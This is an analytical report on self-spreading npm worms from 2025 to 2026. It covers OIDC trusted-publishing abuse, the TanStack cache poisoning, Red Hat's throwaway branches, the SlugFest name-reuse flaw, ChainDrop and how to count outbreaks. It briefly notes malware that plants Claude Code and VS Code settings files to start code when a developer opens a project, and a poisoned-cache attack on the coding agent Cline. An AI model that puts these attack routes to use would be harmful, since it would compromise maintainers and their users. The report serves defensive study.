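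A worm can keep spreading even after many maintainers have upgraded. Suppose each infected maintainer would infect four others if every installer ran scripts, so R is 4. If half of all maintainers move to npm 12, and they are no more or less exposed than the rest, R falls to 2 and the worm still spreads. R falls below 1 only when more than three-quarters have moved. An attacker therefore had little reason to give up install scripts in August.

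Microsoft found that ChainDrop could also use stolen GitHub credentials to add `.claude/settings.json` and `.vscode/tasks.json` to other repositories. If Maya still had an old version of npm, an install on her laptop could put those files into a project she shared with Omar. He could then start the worm by opening that project, even if he had upgraded to npm 12.

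## How worms published through trusted release pipelines

Shai-Hulud published infected packages by copying publish tokens stored on developers' and CI machines. Trusted publishing, GitHub's preferred replacement, uses no stored token. In May and June 2026, attackers still released worms through it, and npm accepted the infected versions as genuine releases from the right projects. The attackers ran their own code where npm had assumed only the project's code would run, so they did not need to forge signatures.

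### How a CI job gets permission to publish

To set up trusted publishing for `tidy-dates`, Maya fills in a form on npm's website with her GitHub repository's owner and name, and the filename of her release workflow, `release.yml`. She can also name a GitHub environment, which is a set of conditions that GitHub imposes on a job, such as running from a particular branch. These entries form a rule, which npm saves without checking, so a typo shows up only when a release fails.

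Each release then follows the same steps:

1. A CI machine starts the job in `release.yml`. The workflow file gives the job permission to request identity tokens.
2. The job asks GitHub for an OIDC token. GitHub signs a statement of the repository, branch and workflow that the job belongs to.
3. The npm tool sends the token to the registry. The registry checks the signature and compares the repository, the workflow filename and any environment with Maya's rule.
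4. If they match, the registry returns a credential that can publish `tidy-dates` and no other package, and that expires within minutes.
5. The job publishes the new version and discards the credential.

Optimism, a blockchain project that releases its packages this way, notes that the credential never sits in storage. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, says the aim is to share fewer long-lived tokens with outside systems. PyPI and RubyGems use the same design, and npm has offered it since July 2025. Braden (2026) proposed it for Apple's Swift language in *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* at the end of November 2026.

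If Maya has deleted her old npm token, a worm that searches her CI machine for one now finds none. Setting up trusted publishing does not delete the token, and npm keeps accepting stored tokens for the package unless she also changes a setting to refuse them. Until September 2026, a package could have only one trusted publishing rule, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges that people with several release workflows had to find workarounds or keep a long-lived token.

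The exchange also relies on the job running only trusted code, because an OIDC token shows which workflow a job belongs to but not what code is running in it. npm's example workflow installs the dependencies, builds the package, runs the tests and publishes in a single job, which has permission to request identity tokens throughout. If Maya copies the example, code from all forty-three packages in her dependency tree can run with that permission. An attacker extracted one of these tokens in May 2026, although npm's documentation says they "cannot be extracted or reused".

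### What provenance records

When a public package comes from a public repository through trusted publishing, npm normally adds a provenance attestation. This signed record identifies the repository, commit, branch and workflow behind the release. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, keeps a copy in a public log, where nobody can change it.

Provenance helps against a thief who has only a stolen publish token. The thief can release a new version of `tidy-dates` from any computer but cannot produce an attestation that names Maya's repository. Endor Labs saw this in a later campaign that began with the popular packages `keyv` and `cacheable`. The malware reached other maintainers' packages mostly through stolen npm tokens, and those releases typically had no provenance. A user who required provenance for packages that normally have it could have rejected those releases.

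An attestation is less useful when the attacker's code runs inside the project's own workflow, because it correctly names the project's repository and workflow as the place where the build happened.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Endor Labs reports that all TanStack maintainers used two-factor authentication, that the project had replaced stored tokens with trusted publishing, and that every release carried signed provenance. An attacker still published 84 infected versions of 42 TanStack packages on 11 May 2026. All 42 packages came from one repository, `TanStack/router`. Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code* reports that each package received two infected versions.

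On 10 May the attacker made a fork (a personal copy) of the repository and added malicious code to it. On 11 May the attacker opened a pull request, the usual way for an outsider to propose a change to an open-source project. This automatically started a TanStack workflow, `bundle-size.yml`. SLSA (2026) explains that the workflow's trigger, `pull_request_target`, made it run the proposed code with the privileges of TanStack's repository instead of the fork's. Nobody at TanStack had to accept the change first.

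The attacker could now run code in TanStack's CI but could not yet publish. npm's rule named `release.yml`, so a token from `bundle-size.yml` would have failed the comparison. But both workflows used the same cache, a store of downloaded files that saves CI from fetching them again for every job. The attacker's code put altered files in the cache under the label that the release workflow would later look up. GitHub let jobs share a cache whatever had triggered them, so a job that a stranger had started could leave files for a job that published releases. (An attack on the coding agent Cline also used a poisoned cache.)

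Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attacker then started the release workflow, while the blog Security Horror (2026) reports that a maintainer started it by merging an ordinary change. The blog's version seems more likely, because the workflow ran from the `main` branch and there is no sign that the attacker could change that branch.

The release job loaded the altered files and ran them. This job did have permission to request identity tokens, and the attacker's code read an OIDC token from the memory of the runner, the program that carries out jobs on a CI machine. The code then used the token to publish directly to npm. Each publish credential covers a single package, but the 42 packages shared a release workflow, so the code could presumably obtain a credential for each in turn. According to Strobes, a security company, the first and last infected versions were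 published 6 minutes and 35 seconds apart.

TanStack's workflow was supposed to publish only if the tests passed. The malicious code broke the tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step and failed, but the code had already published the infected versions itself. No one had stolen an npm token, and no step required a second factor from a maintainer.

An outside researcher noticed the releases within 20 to 26 minutes. TanStack had no alert of its own, and its postmortem, as quoted by devtake, lists this gap among its failings and the broken tests among its strokes of luck. Within the hour, the maintainers marked the versions as deprecated, which warns people who install them but does not block installation. Under npm's policy, they could not remove the files at once because other packages depended on them, and the files stayed available for hours.

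SLSA argues that an alert for packages published during failed runs could have shortened the exposure window by hours. On Rescana's timeline, the gain looks smaller because such an alert could have brought discovery forward by less than half an hour, and most of the exposure came afterward.

The worm then infected other publishers' packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. It also harmed companies that don't publish TanStack packages on npm, such as Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software that faced a ransom demand. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruder had reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

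TanStack removed the `pull_request_target` trigger afterwards. In June, GitHub stopped jobs with less trusted triggers from changing the cache that other workflows use. It also changed its standard tool for fetching code to block code from forks under the triggers attackers most often exploit, unless the project opts out. npm's example workflow now turns caching off, with a comment never to use it in release builds. The September 2025 version did not have this line.

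These changes block attacks through the cache, but attackers do not always need the cache. In July, AsyncAPI's workflow ran a change submitted by a stranger and leaked the credentials of the project's bot account directly.

### Whether the packages had reached SLSA Level 3

Several reports on TanStack stated that the infected packages carried valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for grading how well a project protects its releases against tampering. Level 3 is its highest grade for builds, so if the reports were right, meeting that grade did not stop the worm from publishing infected packages.

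The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the grade was wrong. Level 2 requires the build to run on a hosted service that signs the provenance. npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that:

- one build cannot put false entries into a cache that another build uses;
- a build cannot reach the service's own secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
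- one build cannot affect the environment of a later build.

The project says the TanStack attack broke all three requirements, and that a service that met them would have blocked the cache poisoning. This settles the dispute over the label, since the project wrote the definition and the cache plainly was not isolated. TanStack's builds had never reached Level 3, so the attack was not a failure of Level 3.

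A Level 3 release can still be unsafe. Suppose Maya's release job runs on a Level 3 service and downloads an infected dependency from npm. The malicious code arrives as a normal build input, so it runs even though the service has isolated the build correctly. The code cannot reach the signing key, but it can alter `tidy-dates` before the job publishes it. The SLSA project acknowledges that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no check of the attestation can repair the damage.

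Moving up a level also changes whom users have to trust. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that someone else maintains. This prevents individual developers from tampering with the build steps, but whoever controls the shared workflow can change them.

The SLSA project also recommends rebuilding, in which an independent group builds the same source code on its own machines. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have affected those machines. If the build normally gives identical results everywhere, comparing the rebuilt package with the published one would have exposed the added code.

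### Red Hat and the throwaway branches

On 1 June 2026, three weeks after the TanStack compromise, an attacker used Red Hat's trusted publishing to release infected versions of at least 32 `@redhat-cloud-services` packages, without interfering with any of Red Hat's builds. The infected versions contained Miasma, the worm that attackers hid in native builds two days later. Unit 42 puts the packages' combined downloads at about 80,000 a week and traces the attack to a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account.

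That account could add branches to Red Hat's repositories, but it could not change the `main` branch without a review. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reconstructs how the attacker got around this restriction. The attacker created a branch with a random name and added a workflow file with the same name as the project's real release workflow. Adding the branch started the workflow, which requested an OIDC token and published the infected packages. The attacker then deleted the branch. BoostSecurity recovered nine such branches, none of which had existed for longer than 73 seconds.

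npm accepted the releases because the repository and the workflow filename matched its rule. The rule has no field for the branch. A maintainer can restrict the branch only indirectly, by adding an environment to the rule and telling GitHub which branches may use that environment. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat had not done so, since releases from arbitrary branches succeeded, but it has not seen the rule itself. PyPI's rules have the same gap.

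Red Hat's review requirement therefore protected its source code but not its packages. Anyone who could add a branch could publish, and projects usually let many more people add branches than approve releases. The security researcher Adnan Khan told BoostSecurity that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs, or personal access tokens, are stored secrets that give access to a GitHub account. Khan's description fits Red Hat's apparent setup, but it applies less to a project that allows publishing only from a reviewed branch, because someone with a stolen token would have to get a malicious change past another person. Maintainers who work alone don't have this protection because no one else reviews their changes.

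The attacker stayed active for about nine and a half hours. Fifteen of the packages received three infected versions each between roughly 10:55 and 14:24 UTC, and the attacker was still using the account to add branches after 20:00. By then the attacker was also adding the settings files that start malware when a developer opens a project in Visual Studio Code or Claude Code. npm removed the infected versions, but this did not remove those files. BoostSecurity suspects, but has not confirmed, that malware on the employee's computer had stolen the GitHub credentials.

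The provenance attestation for version 3.6.1 of Red Hat's `types` package lists the branch `oidc-61fff775`, which had existed for about a second. The attestation is still in Sigstore's log. The package passed the usual check, which only looks for provenance from the expected repository. A user's software could have rejected it by accepting only releases from `main`, but that rule would not have helped TanStack's users, because TanStack's attestations listed `main`. Level 3 isolation would not have helped Red Hat's users either, because no build had tampered with another.

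BoostSecurity adds that staged publishing would have held the releases until a maintainer approved them. The feature was optional and had only just become available.

### IronWorm and automatic use of the exchange

IronWorm, which the security company JFrog disclosed on 3 June 2026, made the OIDC exchange part of how it copies itself. In the Red Hat case, the attacker already controlled an account, and at TanStack the attacker had prepared a way into one particular project. According to Zero Hunt's *IronWorm npm*, the worm spreads using OIDC tokens from trusted publishing, receives commands over Tor (a network that hides where traffic comes from), and conceals itself inside the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

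A threat record that SafeDep dates to the same day describes how such copying works. The malware contacts the registry address where CI jobs exchange their tokens, obtains a credential for a package, and publishes an infected version. It does not need a stored credential. The date and method suggest that the record describes IronWorm.

Suppose Omar has deleted his npm token and releases his calendar library only through trusted publishing. He installs an infected version of `tidy-dates` on his laptop. The worm finds no publish token there, and it cannot request an OIDC token because the laptop is not running a CI job. When Omar's release job later installs the same version, the worm runs in a job that GitHub identifies as the calendar library's release workflow, so it can publish an infected version of the library.

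This route is slower than stealing a stored token because the worm has to wait for the release job to run again. Even then, a lock file may keep the infected version out. For a project that releases once a month, the generation interval could stretch from minutes to weeks, which would give the registry far more time to remove the infected version.

A worm with a stolen GitHub credential can avoid the wait by starting a release job itself. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes malware that repeated the Red Hat method in one repository after another. In each, it added a randomly named branch and a workflow called `release.yml`, which it disguised as "Dependabot Updates", after GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. If Omar's laptop held a GitHub token and his rule named no environment, this kind of malware could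 publish a release of his calendar library within minutes.

Attackers were still publishing through trusted pipelines in September. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK linked the GHAPPIER campaign to another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

### SlugFest and abandoned repository names

Researchers at Bloom Security found a way to publish through npm's trusted publishing without getting into the victim's project. They named the flaw SlugFest after the slug, GitHub's term for a repository's address, which combines the owner's name and the repository's name, as in `maya/tidy-dates`. GitHub also gives every owner and repository a number that never changes, even if the name does. Its OIDC tokens contain both the names and the numbers, but npm's rules relied on the names.

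Suppose Maya sets up a rule for `maya/tidy-dates` but never uses it. A year later she changes her GitHub username to `maya-codes`, and the name `maya` becomes free. An attacker registers it, creates a repository called `tidy-dates` and adds a workflow with the filename in Maya's rule. GitHub correctly identifies the job as coming from `maya/tidy-dates`, and npm lets it publish Maya's package. The release also gets a valid provenance attestation, with the repository name that Maya's users expect.

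Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories, and counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, puts their combined downloads at more than a million a month, an average of several hundred per package. That is small compared with TanStack, but a worm can start from a single package. Golan Myers of Bloom said it is unknown whether anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

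Accounts differ on which packages the flaw affected. Zorz describes it as affecting any package whose repository name had become free. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds the condition that the repository had never published a version of the package. The narrower account is probably right, because it quotes Myers explaining that npm ignored the permanent number until the first release. The typical exposed package would then belong to someone who had set up trusted publishing but never used it, which may also explain the modest downloads.

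The table compares the contents of the OIDC tokens in these attacks with the contents of a genuine release's token.

| Detail in the token | Did npm compare it with the rule? | TanStack | Red Hat | Bloom's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and repository name | Yes | Genuine | Genuine | Same name, different repository |
| Workflow filename | Yes | Genuine | Same name, attacker's file | Same name, attacker's file |
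| Branch | Only through an environment | Genuine | Throwaway branch | Attacker's choice |
| Permanent numbers | Only after a first release | Genuine | Genuine | Different |

A stricter rule at npm could have caught the Red Hat releases and Bloom's test, but not the TanStack releases, because their token came from the real release workflow on the real branch.

Bloom reported SlugFest on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. According to Bloom, GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages. On 2 October GitHub announced that each new rule would expire after 48 hours unless the project used it to publish. The first release ties the rule to the repository's permanent number, so a later owner of the name cannot use it. GitHub did not say clearly whether this also covers rules that projects had used before the change.

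npm now also rejects OIDC tokens from jobs that start when someone comments on a GitHub issue, as it already did for `pull_request_target`. Strangers can set off jobs of both kinds. In TanStack's case the stranger's job never asked npm for anything, because it had left its files in the cache for the release job to run.

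## How fast and how widely the package worms spread

An attacker who controls one publishing account or release workflow can infect every package it publishes within minutes. A worm reaches a second publisher only after someone at that publisher installs an infected package or opens an infected project. Most published figures combine spread within a publisher and spread between publishers, so a wave of hundreds of infected packages can involve only a few infected publishers.

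### The waves since September 2025

A wave is one dated outbreak, counted from its first malicious release. A dash in the table means the source reports give no figure.

| Wave | First malicious release (UTC) | Time to most of the releases | Packages | Versions | Exposure window | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | 14 September 2025, 17:58 | About two days | 187 to over 500 | – | – | CrowdStrike |
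| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | 24 November 2025, before 05:00 | Less than a day | 796 to 834 | – | Over two hours for some | AsyncAPI, PostHog, Postman, Zapier, Trigger.dev |
| CanisterWorm | 20 March 2026, by 20:45 | – | At least 47 | – | – | Five publishers |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | April 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, TanStack | 11 May 2026 | One day, with the first 84 in under seven minutes | 169 on npm | 373 | Hours | TanStack, Mistral AI, UiPath, Grafana Labs |
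| Mini Shai-Hulud, @antv | 19 May 2026, 01:39 | About half an hour | 323 | 639 | – | One npm account |
| Miasma, Red Hat | 1 June 2026, about 10:55 | About three and a half hours | At least 32 | Over 90 | – | Red Hat |
| Miasma, native builds | 3 June 2026 | Under two hours | 57 | At least 286 | – | – |
| ChainDrop | 4 August 2026, 09:35 | Under four hours | 384 to 452, with one count of 868 | 1,136 to 2,335 | About 100 minutes for `keyv`, over seven hours for some | About a dozen publishers |
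| Reused Shai-Hulud code | About 7 September 2026 | – | – | 4 | – | – |
| npm and PyPI together | Late September 2026 | – | – | – | – | MemTensor |
| Tensorlake | By 21 October 2026 | – | – | – | – | Tensorlake |

The size of the first wave is uncertain. On 16 September 2025 Krebs on Security reported at least 187 infected packages, while Pandya and colleagues reported nearly 500. The higher total may count several releases of the same package separately. GitHub later said it had removed more than 500 packages, which supports the higher figure unless GitHub also counted releases separately.

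*TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* (Eriksen, 2026) listed 47 packages while the worm was still new, so the final number may be higher. CanisterWorm's wave came less than a day after an attack on Trivy, a security scanner, and Eriksen attributes both to a group called TeamPCP. Unit 42 attributes the two Mini Shai-Hulud waves of May 2026 to the same group. Mini Shai-Hulud's source code became public between those two waves, so code alone is now weak evidence of who started an outbreak.

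Accounts also differ on how fast the Red Hat wave spread. CyberSensus' *Two Separate npm Attacks, One Very Bad Week for Developers* reports that Miasma infected 32 packages across more than 90 versions within 72 seconds. But in BoostSecurity's reconstruction, 15 of those packages each received three infected versions over about three and a half hours. The 72 seconds may describe a single burst of releases.

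The outbreaks after August look smaller or have fewer published details. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports four releases containing a known Shai-Hulud payload, after a gap of 111 days that began around the day of the @antv wave. The worm described in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* ("One worm seized npm and PyPI at the same time"; Antipov, 2026) started when a program ran the infected code, not at installation. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) names the Tensorlake compromise as another case of the same cycle of theft and republishing.

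### ChainDrop

ChainDrop began in the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains the storage library `keyv` and several popular caching packages. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reconstructs the attack from public records. At 09:02 UTC on 4 August 2026, the attacker added the worm to the `keyv` repository in what looked like an ordinary release commit. The commit included a test that expected the malicious install script to run, which made the script look intentional. The attacker deleted the test before the release. Another change made 6.0.0 the version that npm would install for anyone who did not specify one.

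A comment from Wray's account at 09:08 warned others not to publish until someone had investigated, according to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026). The project's own workflow still published `keyv` 6.0.0 at 09:35 through trusted publishing, with valid provenance. Nine of Wray's caching packages followed between 10:09 and 10:14, and an eleventh package, `ecto`, at 10:28.

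ChainDrop started from a `preinstall` script and stole credentials much as earlier worms had. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) found that it spread using only those stolen npm tokens that could change packages and bypass two-factor authentication. It used them to infect and republish packages much as Shai-Hulud had. Datadog Security Labs found that ChainDrop could do this only on Linux and macOS, though it also stole credentials on Windows.

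ChainDrop could spread by adding settings files for Visual Studio Code and Claude Code to as many as 50 branches of a repository. A separate routine could use trusted publishing, but only from one particular workflow of the OpenSearch project. Unit 42 did not see that routine run.

An infected version of `@thiennq/docs-viewer`, a package from an unrelated publisher, appeared three minutes after the `keyv` release. HubSync's first infected release came at 10:12, Ornikar's at 10:19, Deliveroo's at 10:33, Picsart's at 10:37 and OneReach's at 10:39. By 13:20, Likhith had found 433 infected packages outside Wray's projects.

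npm started removing releases at 10:39, and the default version of `keyv` went back to 5.6.0 at about 11:15. That gives `keyv` 6.0.0 an exposure window of roughly 100 minutes. At 18:10, an infected release was still the default version of one Picsart package and one Deliveroo package, more than seven hours after the worm had reached those companies. A single exposure window for the whole wave would hide this difference.

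Unlike the first Shai-Hulud, ChainDrop let its operator redirect copies that were already running. The worm looked up the address of its server in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Later on 4 August, Unit 42 saw the operator replace that address with a single transaction, so blocking the old address was no longer enough. The server could also send new code for the worm to run.

One possible use of that code was to punish victims who revoked their tokens. Likhith reports that the worm installed a program that watched a stolen GitHub token and ran the attacker's command if the token stopped working. Unit 42 found the installer in the code, but nothing that started it. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both findings: the server could choose which machines ran the installer.

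### Why the package counts disagree

Several companies counted ChainDrop's releases while npm was removing them. *Keyv npm Package with 127M Weekly Downloads Compromised in Shai-Hulud Attack* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) gives Aikido's figures, and *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj, 2026) gives Endor Labs' figures. Likhith's figures come from StepSecurity, a company that monitors CI machines. The table compares these figures with counts from Microsoft and from Checkmarx's *Old Father Eternity* (2026).

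| Source | Time of the count (UTC) | Packages | Versions | Versions per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aikido, in Cybersecurity News | 4 August, 11:20 | 868 | 1,381 | 1.6 |
| Raj | 4 August, 18:00 | 384 | 1,136 | 3.0 |
| Likhith | 4 August, 18:10 | 444 | 2,212 | 5.0 |
| Checkmarx | 5 August | 443 | 2,335 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 4 August | Over 400 | – | – |

Timing cannot explain why Aikido counted 868 packages, because its count was the earliest and a running total of infected packages can only rise. The later counts agree much more closely with each other, and Penligent reports that Socket's count eventually reached 452, so the real number is probably around 450. Aikido may have counted some releases as packages, or included some that turned out to be harmless, but its published totals do not show which.

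The version counts differ partly because the researchers had different standards of proof. Raj included a release only after confirming that it contained the same malicious program as the others, and called the total a minimum. The list may omit many infected releases. For example, it includes 15 versions of `@hubsync/web-sdk-react` between 6.3.8 and 6.3.33, while Wiz also lists 6.3.7. The worm raised the last number by one each time, so if it published every version from 6.3.7 to 6.3.33, there were 27 infected releases, and Raj lists a little over half of them.

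These repeated releases also explain why there were about five times as many versions as packages. Raj's list shows packages receiving one small update after another. For example, `@servicetitan/hammer-icon` had seven infected releases, from 1.2.1 to 1.2.7. This pattern fits repeated releases better than it fits Likhith's explanation, which is that the worm republished whole version histories.

Suppose a company has fifty packages and many of its builds install them. One build becomes infected, finds a publishing token and publishes a malicious version of each package. A second build installs one of these versions, finds the same token and publishes another fifty. The number of malicious versions has doubled, but the worm has not reached a new package or publisher. The worm's publishing routine makes this kind of repeated publishing likely, although no public record connects each release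 to the build that produced it.

Some news reports confused the number of packages with the number of package versions. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* uses the figure for packages, while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) uses it for package versions. The agency's wording matches Aikido's total of 1,381 versions.

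Even an accurate count of compromised packages can include some that could not spread the worm. In the November 2025 wave, Aikido found releases that contained the loader but not the main file it was supposed to start. These releases count as compromised, but installing them would not have led to another infection.

### Downloads, repositories and infected machines

A headline about a worm may give the number of downloads of the affected packages, downloads of their malicious versions, GitHub repositories the worm created, or machines that ran it. One of these figures can be thousands of times larger than another.

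A package's download count covers all its versions, including the safe ones, and usually describes a period before the attack. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, uses monthly counts, and Raj's title uses weekly ones. These totals measure how popular the packages were, and they count many installs more than once. ESLint depends on `file-entry-cache`, which depends on `flat-cache`, which depends on `keyv`, so a new install of ESLint can add one download to the totals of all three dependencies. Raj puts the weekly downloads of Wray's eleven packages at about 515 million and warns that they overlap.

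Download counts for the malicious versions would be more informative, but none of these reports gives one for `keyv` 6.0.0. At 153.7 million downloads a week, `keyv` averages roughly 915,000 downloads an hour, or 1.5 million in 100 minutes. That is about 1% of the weekly figure and includes every version, so the count for 6.0.0 alone must be smaller still.

Most of those 1.5 million downloads were probably of safe versions. Jha points out in *Keyv and Cacheable Supply Chain Attack Explained* that version ranges such as `^5.0.0` kept 6.0.0 out of existing projects. This did not protect users of `flat-cache` or `file-entry-cache`, whose infected releases looked like small fixes. Downloading a malicious version does not always cause an infection, since mirrors and security scanners download packages without installing them.

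Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* counted repositories that the worm created to store stolen data in the November 2025 wave, not existing projects that it damaged. Aikido later counted 26,300. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one GitHub account can hold many such repositories. In ChainDrop, Unit 42 found 453 in five accounts, or about 90 per account.

Repository counts are also hard to compare between waves. The November worm sent its stolen data to GitHub by default, whereas ChainDrop normally sent it to the operator's server and used GitHub only if that failed. ChainDrop could therefore have infected many machines without creating any repositories. The @antv wave created more than 2,700 repositories, according to daily.dev, about six times as many as ChainDrop, but it may not have had six times as many victims.

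Counting infected machines requires evidence from the machines themselves. StepSecurity's monitoring tool records the network connections of CI jobs, and anyone can view the records for public projects. Likhith searched about 44,000 public CI runs from an eight-hour period for connections to ChainDrop's server. Fifteen runs matched. Five were StepSecurity's own tests, and the other ten belonged to Backstage, an open-source tool for building developer portals.

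That is about one run in 4,400. It is the most direct evidence of how often the worm ran, but it covers only projects that had chosen to install a security monitor, so it is not a random sample of CI machines. It also leaves out developers' laptops. Unit 42 detected the worm running in ten environments, but that count also depends on who uses its products.

Backstage had a lock file, but its tests create a new application each time and install the newest packages that the version ranges allow. One test contacted the attacker's server at 09:40, half an hour before the infected `flat-cache` appeared. `keyv` 6.0.0 was the only likely source at that time, so some range in the new application must have accepted it. Likhith found no sign that Backstage lost any lasting credentials. Each affected job had only a temporary GitHub token, which expired when the job ended. The worm infected ten runs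 but apparently gained nothing that would help it spread.

### One stolen account or many

A high rate of publication does not show that a worm is infecting many people. Datadog Security Labs gives exact times for Wray's packages. The nine caching packages appeared between 10:09:44 and 10:14:41, which is 297 seconds. With eight gaps between nine releases, the average gap was 37 seconds:

297 ÷ 8 ≈ 37 seconds, or about 1.6 releases a minute.

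A single GitHub account was behind all nine. The TanStack attacker was faster still, publishing 84 releases in 6 minutes and 35 seconds, or about 13 a minute. After leaving Wray's packages, ChainDrop published 2,201 versions in 222 minutes. That is about ten a minute, slightly slower than the TanStack attacker, even though ChainDrop was using credentials from about a dozen publishers.

An attacker can produce a burst like this without a worm. Makari reports in *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* that an attacker released new versions of 141 packages in 45 minutes on 17 June 2026. All belonged to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, and each new version depended on the same malicious package. The attacker did not need to infect a second publisher to reach them.

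ChainDrop did infect other publishers, but they account for a small part of its package count. Likhith's list allows a rough division of the 433 packages outside Wray's projects:

| Publisher | Infected packages |
|---|---|
| OneReach (`@onereach` and `@or-sdk`) | 152 |
| ServiceTitan | 141 |
| Qlik (`@qlik` and `@nebula.js`) | 50 |
| Ornikar | 42 |
| All others | 48 |

Four companies had 89% of these packages. If the worm reached twelve new publishers, then twelve packages were the first infected from their publisher, and the other 421 were further packages from the same publishers. By this measure, about 97% of the growth came from these bursts within a publisher and 3% from new publishers. The split is approximate because some companies may have lost more than one token.

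The small share from new publishers still mattered. If ChainDrop had infected nobody outside Wray's projects, it would have stopped at 11 packages instead of 444. Each new publisher added an average of 36 packages, and OneReach alone added more than four times that many. The size of a wave depends heavily on whether the worm happens to reach a company with many packages and a token that covers all of them.

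Other waves had a different balance. TanStack's 42 packages were a quarter of the 169 infected by the end of 11 May, so most belonged to publishers that the worm reached later. Eight days later, the @antv wave was close to a pure burst. Socket's *Active Supply Chain Attack Compromises @antv Packages on npm* (2026) connects the affected packages to a single npm account, `atool`. About 317 malicious versions appeared around 01:39 UTC and another 314 around 02:05. VPNCentral's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* gives a total of 639 versions of 323 packages, roughly what two rounds of releases from one account would produce.

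The package counts do not show how many generations a worm went through. ChainDrop could have reached all twelve new publishers directly from Wray's packages, or it could have spread from each publisher to the next. Elastic Security Labs noticed that the worm's main file had one name in Wray's packages and another in the packages it infected later. The file name therefore distinguishes Wray's packages from later infections, but it does not distinguish a package infected on the first hop from one infected on the fifth.

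Dividing the number of new infections by the number of infected publishers does not give a useful estimate of R either. Wray and the twelve other publishers caused twelve new infections, an average of 12 ÷ 13, or 0.92. The average is the same whether Wray's packages infected all twelve or the worm passed along a chain. Any finished outbreak that starts with one case gives an average just below 1, even if R was well above 1 in the first hour. To estimate R, researchers would need to know who infected whom and when.

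The order of events suggests that many of the new publishers were infected with ChainDrop directly from Wray's packages. In the 34 minutes between the release of `keyv` 6.0.0 and the first of the infected caching packages, only one other publisher released an infected version. The infected `flat-cache` came out at 10:10:55, and six more publishers had released infected versions by 10:39. This is consistent with most projects refusing the new major version of `keyv` but accepting the small update to `flat-cache`. Wray's packages were also far more popular than those the worm infected later, so unrelated developers were much more likely to install one of them.

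Eight publishers, including Wray, had released infected packages by 10:39, 64 minutes after the start. If this growth had been exponential, the number would have doubled about every 21 minutes. But if one very popular package infected most of these publishers, growth would have slowed once npm removed that package, and a projection based on the first hour would be far too high.

The November 2025 wave offers better evidence because some victims traced their infections. AsyncAPI's packages infected both Postman and Zapier, so one publisher caused at least two further infections. Postman's build was infected and passed the worm on within about fifteen minutes. A generation can be that short when CI installs an infected package and has a token available, but two cases are too few to give an average for the wave.

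The number of infected versions can also keep rising after the worm has stopped reaching new packages. On 16 September 2025, Eriksen told Krebs on Security that infected versions were still appearing but that the worm had not reached any new packages for about six hours.

### The IndonesianFoods flood

The largest package count of the period came from a program that researchers named IndonesianFoods, which flooded npm with new packages in November 2025 without needing to infect any maintainers. On 13 November, Infosecurity Magazine put the number at 44,000, about a hundred times ChainDrop's total. News reports called both of them worms.

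A program like this publishes packages under new names from accounts that its operator already controls, so it needs no stolen tokens. But Maya's project will not install one of these packages as an update, because none of her version ranges refers to it. She would have to add it by name or use another package that depends on it. ChainDrop's releases, by contrast, reached people who already used and trusted the infected packages.

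A package worm can speed up as it infects more publishers, since each new publisher's machines can infect others, but a flood grows at a steady rate that depends on how many accounts the operator has and how fast the registry accepts packages from them. A flood infects no maintainers, so its R by that measure is zero, however many packages it publishes. At TanStack's rate of one release every 4.8 seconds, a single account could publish 44,000 packages in about two and a half days.

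## How outbreaks were detected and stopped

A package worm outbreak ends when defenders remove infected releases and revoke stolen credentials faster than the worm reaches new publishers. Splitting the reproduction number, R, into parts shows what each defence has to achieve.

### The containment formula

Suppose a worm has just stolen Maya's publishing credentials. Four quantities determine how many more publishers it reaches through her packages:

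- r is the number of times an hour that people and build machines try to install any package she can publish.
- T is the exposure window in hours.
- p is the chance that an install gives the worm a publishing identity it does not already have.
- c is the share of installs that cooldowns block.

There are r × T attempted installs during the exposure window. Cooldowns let through a share of 1 − c, and a share p of those gives the worm a new publisher. Therefore

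R = r × T × p × (1 − c).

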